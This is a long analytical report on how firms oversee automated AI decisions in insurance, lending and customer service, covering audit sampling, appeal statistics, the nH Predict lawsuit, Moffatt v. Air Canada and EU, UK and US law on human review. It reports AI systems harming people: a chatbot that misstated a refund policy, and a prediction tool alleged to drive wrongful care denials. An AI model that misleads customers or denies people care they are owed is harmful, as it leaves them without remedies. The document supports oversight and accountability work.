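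New kinds of case need a different trigger from ambiguous ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity rejection, for cases where the available facts leave the answer unclear, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike those in the training data. A confidence score is designed to detect ambiguity, and it can be very high for a kind of case that was absent from the training data. To detect novelty, a firm can place a separate filter in front of the model to compare each case with the training data. The filter works independently of the model, so the firm can add it to a system from any supplier. But because the filter has no access to the model's answer, it will not flag an ordinary-looking case that the model gets wrong.

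A familiar case can also need a new answer. If a court changes how insurers must interpret "storm damage", new claims will look just like old ones, so neither filter will flag them. Someone who knows about the ruling has to add a rule.

Drift is a gradual change in the cases or in the relation between the facts and the right answer, as happened to car lenders in the pandemic. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations monitor AI in use. They explain that a model's performance can fall without an obvious system failure, while technical measures such as memory use stay normal. Software can watch for changes in the incoming data, but few of the studies tested their methods in realistic production settings. If the software warns that applicants' incomes have changed, the firm still has to check the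 decisions themselves to find out whether they are worse.

Even a perfect confidence score would not reveal an error caused by wrong information from an earlier step, such as the surgeon's misfiled letter, because the refusal is correct given the information the system has. Hendrickx and colleagues list broken sensors among the causes of unusual data, but a false record can look just like a correct one.

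Adjusting triggers based on what reviewers do can widen these gaps. Cheng and Cheng suggest that a firm may be able to safely automate actions similar to those people repeatedly approve. That is reasonable only if the reviewers were actually checking the actions.

### Auditing decisions that met no trigger

A firm can estimate how many errors the system fails to flag by auditing a random sample of unflagged cases. If 300 such cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate among unflagged cases is about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

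These limits assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they notice only 80% of errors and find none in 300 cases, the limit is about 1.2%.

#### Estimating the capture rate

The audit also provides an estimate of the errors in unflagged decisions, which is needed to calculate the capture rate. In the invented example with a 60% capture rate, reviewers correct 144 flagged errors. If they catch 80% of planted errors, the flagged cases must have contained about 180 errors. The 9,000 unflagged decisions contain another 120, so an audit of 300 of them would find about four.

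Four errors in 300 cases are consistent with an error rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%, or roughly 30 to 300 errors in all the unflagged decisions. The capture rate could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 85%. An audit of 3,000 cases that found 40 errors would narrow that range to between about 52% and 68%. But at 15 minutes a case, the larger audit would take 750 hours. Adding the 250 hours spent on flagged cases brings the total to 1,000 hours, more than the 833 hours needed for full review.

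The firm can spread the work by auditing 300 decisions in each of ten similar periods, with each audit taking 75 hours. Together, the audits give a good estimate of the average capture rate, although the system may have changed by then. The smaller audits are still useful as warnings. If one finds four errors and the next finds 15, the firm should investigate without waiting for the rest.

#### Rare errors that do serious harm

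Finding no errors in a sample of 300 decisions reveals very little about an error that occurs once in 10,000. A sample that size has only a 3% chance of containing the error, and the firm would need about 30,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This hardly matters if the error is a $5 mistake in a refund, but an upper limit of 1% on the overall error rate is not enough reassurance if the error is a refusal of urgent treatment.

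The firm can instead choose which decisions to review by how serious they are. If only 200 of an insurer's 10,000 decisions concern urgent treatment, experts can read all 200 in 50 hours. They should do so before the decisions take effect, because an audit months later would come too late for the patient. When there are too many serious decisions to read them all, the firm can review a larger share of them than of the others.

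An organization that audits some types of decision at a higher rate than others has to weight the results. Suppose an insurer audits 150 of 500 unflagged denials and finds three errors, and audits 150 of 8,500 unflagged payments and finds one. The denials contain an estimated ten errors and the payments about 57, or 67 in total. Applying the combined rate of four in 300 to all 9,000 decisions would give 120, because denials make up half of the sample but only 500 of the 9,000 decisions.

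The insurer should still choose some of the cases it audits entirely at random, to find dangerous mistakes that nobody foresaw. Auditors should record both the number of errors and how much harm each one caused. One unexpected refusal of urgent treatment in that sample is reason enough to search for others like it.

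## Whether appeals and handoffs repair decisions nobody reviewed

Audits cost money, so firms that use exception-based operation often count on customers to find the remaining errors. For this to work, a customer must notice a wrong refusal, complain and reach someone who will correct it, and any of those steps can fail. The best figures on how often people challenge a refusal and win come from US health coverage, because federal rules make many insurers publish them.

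These figures cover all denials, whether made by people or software, so they don't show how appeals work for AI decisions in particular. Congress is considering a bill that would require some insurers to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF.

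### How many patients appeal

People on Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older Americans, can choose a private Medicare Advantage plan instead of the government's own coverage. In 2024 these plans decided nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

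Appeals are much rarer in the marketplace plans that individuals buy through HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for in-network care. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its counts give 63%. With either figure, appeals overturned only about one in 900 of all denials.

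Many of those customers may have had nothing worth appealing. Of the reasons insurers gave for denials, 5% concerned medical necessity and 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. People also fix some mistakes without an appeal by correcting and resubmitting the claim, and the count of denials leaves out claims that were then paid.

| Plans | What insurers decided | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
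|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Prior authorisation | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Standard prior authorisation | 12% | No figure | 67% |
| Marketplace, 2024 | In-network claims after treatment | 19% | About 0.3% | 34% |
| Marketplace, 2025 | Standard prior authorisation | 18% | No figure | 43% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows do not show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. The 2025 figures also don't include the number of people who appealed, because insurers have to publish only percentages. An insurer that reports 0% of appeals approved does not have to disclose whether it received any.

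### What a high overturn rate can show

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 80.7% of appealed denials were overturned, but most denials were never appealed. Overturned denials made up 9.3% of all denials, upheld ones made up 2.2%, and the remaining 88.5% were not appealed. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

To find the share of all denials that were wrong, we still need the probability that a patient appeals a wrong denial. If appeals always reach the right answer, the share is 9.3% divided by that probability.

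| Chance that a wrongly denied patient appeals | Share of all denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.3% | None |
| 50% | 19% | About 380,000 |
| 20% | 46% | About 1.5 million |
| 11.5% | 81% | About 2.9 million |

The last row assumes that patients are equally likely to appeal whether the denial was right or wrong. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, in which case the true figure would be closer to those in the higher rows. But the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and the overturn rate stayed above 80% throughout. If only patients with the strongest cases had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals in later years should have failed more often. This suggests that many unchallenged denials were also wrong, but the evidence is not conclusive because changes in the mix of treatments could have hidden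 a rise in failed appeals.

In a rare direct check, Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them. Appeals should work better for an insurer whose letters reach its customers, but a customer's silence still wouldn't show that they agreed with the decision.

A denial overturned on appeal may have been reasonable when it was made. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. A more accurate model would not prevent that kind of denial, but asking for the document before refusing might.

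Overturn rates also depend on what happens if the insurer refuses again. In Medicare Advantage, but not in the marketplace plans, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to take the first appeal seriously. The insurer Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in its marketplace plans. The two groups of customers and their treatments differ, so the automatic review may explain only part of the gap.

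Many insurance customers do not know that they can appeal to someone outside their insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with marketplace plans believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Among all insured adults who had a problem with their coverage, one in ten filed a formal appeal.

In the earlier example of 10,000 AI decisions, exception-based operation with a 60% capture rate left 164 wrong decisions. Suppose all 164 hurt the customer. If 11.5% of those customers appeal and all of them win, appeals repair about 19 decisions. At the marketplace rate of 0.3%, appeals would repair fewer than one on average.

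### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about AI and appeals concerns nH Predict, a tool used by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. For patients who leave hospital for short-term care in a skilled nursing facility, the tool estimates how long they will stay, how much therapy they will need and how far they will recover. The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege, according to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, that the tool compares each patient with a database of six million others and that employees who depart from its predictions risk dismissal.

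One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer decided he could safely go home although a physical therapist's notes still described weak muscles. He lost his appeal and paid about $150,000 to stay in the facility until he died about a year later. Dale Tetzloff, who had suffered a stroke, appealed when coverage ended after 20 days and won another 20. His doctor had recommended 100 days, but later requests failed. He paid about $70,000, even though his first appeal would count as a success in the statistics.

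According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and kept using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the 90% is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. If both figures are right, appeals reversed about 0.18% of denials and left 99.8% unexamined, so the tool's error rate across all denials could be far below 90% or even above it.

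#### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict decides coverage. According to the memorandum, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that the care is necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on the tool, which would mean that a doctor reviews each case before care is denied.

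According to the same account, coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs the facility, though the company says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. An early predicted discharge could lead to an earlier review of whether to stop paying. Even if a doctor then makes every denial independently, the prediction may affect how many of these decisions are made and when.

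Official figures on naviHealth are striking but inconclusive. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general, covers 19 Medicare Advantage companies. In June 2024, naviHealth handled half of the requests they received for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of those requests, while insurers denied 11% of the ones they handled themselves and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials and 95% of appealed denials overall. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of all denials in the report, far more than the 0.2% in the complaint, but the complaint is largely about ending stays and the report is about admissions.

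UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, so the 97% does not measure the tool's accuracy. If this is right, doctors made those denials, and the figure would show that human review of each decision can still produce denials that almost never survive an appeal.

High denial rates also don't show that software is the cause. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict in either setting.

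#### The case in late 2026

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

In its March 2026 *Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how its nH Predict tool works, whether the company designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, and what its internal AI review board did, but not the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase is circumstantial evidence about the tool's effect, since naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time.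 The court left for a later stage whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The claims about the tool are still allegations, and the case is some way from trial. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Her *Scheduling Order* (1 September 2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines. Georgetown Law's list of filings shows another scheduling order on 18 September, so the December dates may have changed.

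### Customers who get stuck with a bot

In customer service, the equivalent of an appeal is often a handoff, in which an AI system transfers a conversation or case to a person. Customers who reach a person still may not get a remedy.

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. According to the chatbot, he could buy a ticket right away and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days and sent a screenshot of the conversation. An employee admitted that the chatbot's wording had been misleading, but the airline still did not refund the difference.

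In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

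Moffatt had evidence, a clear loss and the patience to pursue a few hundred dollars for more than a year. A customer who believed the same advice but kept no screenshot would have had a weaker case, and one who never applied for the refund would not have discovered the mistake. The ruling gave Moffatt a remedy but did not require the airline to look for other affected customers.

#### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

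Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and had cut repeat inquiries by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting agents so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna kept the assistant for routine questions, so it was repairing its exception-based operation rather than returning to human handling of every inquiry.

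Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August, apologised, and admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the roles. The bank had misjudged how many staff it needed, but these accounts don't establish how often the bot gave customers wrong answers.

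Firms can misjudge staffing because they count contained calls, which a bot ends without involving a person, as solved problems. Suppose 1,000 people call a bank and the bot ends 700 of the calls, so containment is 70%. It has solved 500 problems, and the other 200 callers have given up. If 120 of those who gave up call again the next day and the bot ends 84 of the new calls, containment is still 70%, and the bot appears to have handled 784 inquiries. A better measure is how many customers come back about the same problem within a week, by any channel. This still misses people who stop trying, so the bank should also contact a random sample of customers who did not return.

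### What makes a handoff work

Customers need to see how to reach a person when they need one. Some have a legal right to human review, but that right helps little if they are not told about it when they are refused. The system also should not be able to block a request for a person. One reader's comment below the HEALTH CARE un-covered article says FedEx's automated phone line repeated the same question and hung up when the caller asked for a person, and transferred the call only after about ten attempts. This is a single unverified complaint, but a firm can easily check for the problem by having employees pose as customers and count the steps needed to reach a person.

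For serious decisions, the firm can refer cases for review without waiting for an appeal, as Medicare Advantage does by sending upheld denials to an independent reviewer. An insurer could do the same when its system automatically refuses urgent care. Automatic referral protects people who are ill, confused or unaware of their rights, who are the least likely to appeal.

The employee who takes over needs the customer's messages, the documents and a record of what the system has already done. If the employee doesn't have these, the customer has to start again, and the employee may repeat a refund or miss a deadline. A summary written by the same system is a poor substitute, because it can omit whatever the system missed.

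The employee must also be able to change the result. Air Canada's employee could see that the chatbot had misled Moffatt, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal. A firm could let front-line staff honour any written promise from its chatbot up to, say, $1,000, and send larger sums to a manager who can decide the same day. The firm would lose some money to false claims, but it can check claims against its own copy of the conversation.

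A time limit is most useful when the firm also decides what happens if it misses the deadline. A growing backlog saves the firm money if unanswered appeals leave refusals in place, but costs it money if disputed refunds go through automatically after five working days. Automatic refunds therefore give managers a reason to hire enough staff. Automatic payment would be risky for a large fraud claim, so the firm could instead make a partial payment or move the case to a senior employee when time runs out.

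#### Correcting the cases nobody challenged

One successful appeal can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. Suppose an insurer's system misreads a clause and wrongly refuses 2,000 claims. If 1% of the customers appeal and all of them win, the insurer pays 20 claims and leaves the other 1,980 unpaid, even though its records show that every appeal succeeded.

To find the other affected claims, the insurer has to know which clause, software version and data each decision used. It can then search for every decision with the same cause, decide those claims again and pay what it owes without waiting for complaints. The search should not be limited to refusals, because the same misreading may also have caused underpayments. After correcting the software, the insurer should rerun the disputed claims to confirm that the fault is gone.

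Appeals are most valuable to a firm that operates by exception when they alert it to a wider problem. Few customers get a remedy through appeals, but even one of those 20 appeals would have been enough to start the search. The firm wastes that information if its appeals team only closes its own cases.

### When a quick answer with easy reversal is better

Defenders of automation can reply that slow review also harms customers, and harms all of them rather than only the few who get a wrong decision. Insurers in the 2025 KFF data took a median of about one day to answer a standard prior authorisation request, when federal rules allowed Medicare Advantage plans 14 days. KFF thinks the growing use of technology, including AI, probably explains part of that speed. The median does not show how long the slowest cases took, but few patients would choose to wait two weeks for an approval that software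 could give at once.

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 refund requests. Its staff would take five days over each one and wrongly refuse 20. Software would answer immediately and wrongly refuse 50. Under either system, an employee would reverse a wrong refusal within a day of a complaint. If 80% of the wrongly refused customers complain, ten go without their refund under automation and four under staff review, but automation spares the whole group nearly 5,000 days of waiting. For a $25 refund, many customers would probably accept that. If only 10% complain, 45 customers go without their refund under automation and 18 under staff review, and automation is much harder to defend.

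The argument is therefore strongest where customers can see the mistake, complaining takes little effort, and waiting for the correction does them little harm. A missing refund usually meets all three conditions. A loan with an interest rate half a point too high doesn't meet the first, because the borrower has no way of knowing the right rate. An insurer's decision to stop paying for a nursing facility doesn't meet the third, because a patient who cannot afford to stay may have to leave before the appeal is over. The insurer could make that decision easier to reverse by continuing to pay until the appeal ends, but it would then pay during weak appeals as well as strong ones.

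A firm that relies on this argument can test it by auditing a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. If the audit finds few errors, most of the customers who stayed silent had no reason to appeal. If it finds many, the firm needs better triggers for handoffs or a person to review those refusals before they take effect.

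## What the law requires of each arrangement

The law limits a firm's choice between per-decision review and exception-based operation, even if its audits find almost no errors. European data protection law restricts important decisions in which no person takes part, and several American states forbid health insurers from denying care unless a clinician is involved. But the EU, the UK and California do not require a person to approve every AI decision. A firm's duties depend on the kind of decision and its effect on the customer, and some of the best-known rules do not yet apply as of December 2026.

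### When a firm can leave a decision to software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a $15 goodwill payment for a late parcel would rarely be significant enough.

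A firm can automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. For sensitive data, such as medical records, the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

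A lender that operates by exception will usually rely on the contract exception, but it may be hard to show that automation is "necessary", since people read loan applications for decades. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators say that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same end. They accept that volume can make it necessary, such as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. A lender with 1,000 applications a day could hire enough staff to read them all, but this would be slower and more expensive. The guidelines do not specify how much slower or more expensive human review must be for automation to count as necessary.

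Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones. An insurer that pays claims automatically and sends every proposed refusal to a handler therefore still needs one of the article's legal exceptions for large payments. Customers seldom object to being paid in full, so the insurer's main legal risk is in partial payments.

#### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for details of her score. The agency told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision about her.

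The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had made no decision, or from the lender, which did not know how the score worked.

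The ruling weakens a common defence of per-decision review. Even when a bank employee signs every refusal, the score behind it may still be a solely automated decision if she nearly always follows it. The agency that produced the score then needs an exception under Article 22, whatever the bank does.

It is less clear what the ruling means for a firm that runs its own model. Such a firm holds both the score and the reasons for the refusal, so the customer doesn't lose protection because two companies hold them separately. An insurer could also argue that its handlers should usually agree with an accurate system, and that agreement alone doesn't make their review worthless. But the customer is not better off just because the same firm produces the score and signs the decision. The safest reading for a firm is that it needs evidence of what its reviewers add, especially if they rarely change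 a decision.

#### The unfinished reform of Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which firms may automate significant decisions. A firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead, which would resolve the lender's question of whether automation is "necessary". The law firm Arendt presents the change as a clarification in *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

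The member states seem unwilling to accept the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) finds that the change appears to be gone from the text that governments discussed early in 2026. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no amendments on automated decisions among the GDPR amendments in that position. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two sides adopt a final text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

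#### More room for automation in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 but has replaced most of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows a firm to automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three exceptions. The firm still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, such as a legitimate business interest.

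In return, the firm must give customers information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble a good appeals process, and they apply to exception-based operation whenever an unflagged decision is significant.

The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. If an automated decision depends even partly on someone's health records, the firm needs their explicit consent. Without it, the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or allowed by law. A UK insurer can therefore automate a refusal to pay for a stolen bicycle much more easily than a refusal to pay for surgery.

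For ordinary loans, the rules may differ little in practice between London and Frankfurt, since lenders in Frankfurt can often use the contract exception and must then provide much the same safeguards as lenders in London. The UK reform matters more where there is no contract, for example when a firm screens people for fraud before agreeing to deal with them.

### What makes human involvement meaningful

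All these rules depend on what counts as a solely automated decision. Under the UK statute, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. EU regulators read the GDPR similarly and warn firms that they cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. California's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover systems that replace or "substantially replace" human decisions, and define the human involvement that exempts a system.

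| Source | What the reviewer must have | What she must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulators' 2018 guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision | Consider all the relevant data |
| UK statute of 2025 | No list | Take a meaningful part in the decision; the extent of profiling is relevant |
| Guidance on AI from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO | Authority and competence to go against the system | Weigh up the recommendation, using all the input data and other relevant factors |
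| California's regulations | Authority to change the decision, and knowledge of how to interpret the output | Analyse the output and any other relevant information |

"Profiling" in the UK statute means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as reliability or likely behaviour. The more a decision depends on such an evaluation, the harder it is to show that human involvement was meaningful. The statute also lets ministers specify what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

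The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches had the authority and competence to change them, but they would still fail the EU, ICO and California tests because they did not look at the patients' files. Laura's spoiled-food claim is a closer case. The employee can refuse to approve the payment, but she starts from the AI's summary. If she can open the documents behind it and does so when something looks odd, she probably passes. If she sees only the summary, it is hard to argue that she considers all the relevant data.

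In exception-based operation, an unflagged decision is solely automated, however well people choose the triggers or audit a sample afterwards, because those people do not take part in each decision. An employee who hears an appeal provides one of the safeguards the law requires, but the appeal does not change whether the original decision was solely automated.

#### Uber's fraud team

Courts have examined firms' claims that people reviewed their automated decisions. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud, and told the drivers that employees had examined their cases. The Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021 that people had taken part in the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It regarded the employees' involvement as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained their qualifications and knowledge.

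Both courts applied the same article to the same process and differed mainly over how much proof to demand. If a court accepts an employee's name on the file as proof, almost any approval step will do. If it wants to know what the employee looked at and was able to judge, the firm needs records that many firms do not have.

#### Lawful review that does not work

None of the tests in the table sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. A claims handler can read the whole file, know the policy and have full authority, yet still miss most of the system's errors because she saw its answer first, and her involvement would probably still be meaningful in law. The experiments on human oversight suggest that such reviewers are common, so compliance with these tests is weak evidence that the review protects anyone.

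The ICO comes closest to testing the result, and warns in its guidance that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have really assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is a reason for suspicion, but it does not prove that the decisions are solely automated. The law does not require firms to test their reviewers with planted errors, but a firm that did would have much better evidence of real assessment than a log of approvals.

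### How an exemption can reward nominal review

The special duties on automated decisions don't apply to a firm that has meaningful human involvement. This gives the firm a reason to provide real review, but a stronger reason to provide inexpensive review that only looks meaningful.

For the lender with 300 proposed refusals a day, real review costs $1,250 a day at $25 an hour. If the lender admits that the refusals are automated, it must offer human intervention. If 10% of refused applicants ask for it and each request takes half an hour, that costs $375 a day, plus the cost of the notices. But if an employee clicks "approve" on each refusal after 20 seconds, the lender spends about $42 a day and claims that the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

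The claim is legally wrong because 20 seconds of clicking is not meaningful involvement. The lender has broken Article 22, and GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But someone has to discover the breach first, and the applicant, who receives a letter saying that an employee reviewed the case, has no way to learn how long she spent on it.

A firm's claim that a person made the decision can also deny the applicant the facts needed to challenge that claim. People subject to a solely automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a case about an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. A firm that insists a person decided can refuse to give this explanation, and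 the applicant must first prove that the review was nominal. Green's criticism that human oversight policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable applies especially here, because the law gives firms a benefit for appearing to review decisions.

California increased this incentive when it narrowed its rules. An early draft of the regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many systems whose output a person approves. The final version left this out. A business with qualifying human involvement therefore does not need to provide the advance notice, opt-out or access to information that the regulations otherwise require. Even a business without it can avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

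#### Giving customers rights either way

Legislators can remove the incentive by giving customers the same rights whether or not a person signed the decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does this for consumer loans, and member states must apply it from 20 November 2026. An applicant can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is not solely automated. The applicant can obtain an explanation, give their point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

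Under the directive, a lender that clicks through 300 refusals gains little by doing so, since applicants can request a review anyway. But a lender whose staff read every application carefully has the same duty to review refusals on request, and may have to review some cases twice. Its refusals should be easier to defend, but it gets no legal credit for the first review. The directive also excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, so lenders still have an incentive to click through refusals for some of the largest loans households seek.

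### When a person must be able to step in

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware of automation bias and be able to disregard or reverse an output or stop the system. A firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

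This duty is to make intervention possible, and it does not require a person to approve each output. The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which leaves room for both arrangements. The strongest evidence for this reading is that the same article requires approval of individual outputs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must generally verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

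An overseer can hardly override a loan refusal she never sees, which is one difficulty with this reading. A strict interpreter could say that the power to disregard an output "in any particular situation" is meaningless if most outputs take effect in a second. A lender can answer that the article also provides for reversing outputs, which someone can do on appeal, and for stopping the system. That answer is stronger for loans than for decisions whose harm nobody can undo. For those decisions, proportionate oversight may well mean approval in advance, even though Article 14 has no general rule requiring it.

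The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers only some decisions about customers. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include refunds or private insurers' decisions on claims, although public health benefits come under a separate entry. A health insurer's pricing model may therefore fall under Article 14 while the model it uses to decide whether to pay for an operation does not.

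The high-risk rules do not bind lenders yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Society for Computers and Law reports that the amending law was adopted on 29 June 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and will continue to apply alongside Article 14. A lender could then satisfy Article 14 with a well-trained overseer on the loop and still need an exception under Article 22 for every refusal the overseer does not take part in.

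### When a person must decide

The clearest mandates for human decisions are in American health insurance. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI and other software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

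The law also prohibits the software that helps the reviewer from basing its determination only on data about a group of patients. An insurer could use a prediction drawn from millions of earlier cases, but it would also have to consider the particular patient's broken leg and weak muscles.

SB 1120 does not clearly require a person to make approvals. It bans software from denying, delaying or modifying care, so an insurer can argue that automatic approvals remain lawful. The sentence about who can make a "determination" is broader and, taken alone, might include approvals. The narrower reading fits the law's purpose better and produces the combination of fast automatic approvals and human review of refusals that the American Medical Association favours.

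Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Texas forbids using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent judgement. Nebraska forbids using AI as the sole basis for such a denial. Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with nominal review, because a doctor's brief agreement can serve as the second basis. Under Arizona's wording, a court can at least examine whether the medical director exercised any independent judgement.

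State insurance laws do not apply to most plans that large employers fund themselves, or to coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. Federal rules fill part of the gap. In Medicare Advantage, they require a doctor or other health professional with suitable expertise to review a medical-necessity denial before the plan issues it. UnitedHealth says its doctors carried out this kind of review in the nH Predict dispute.

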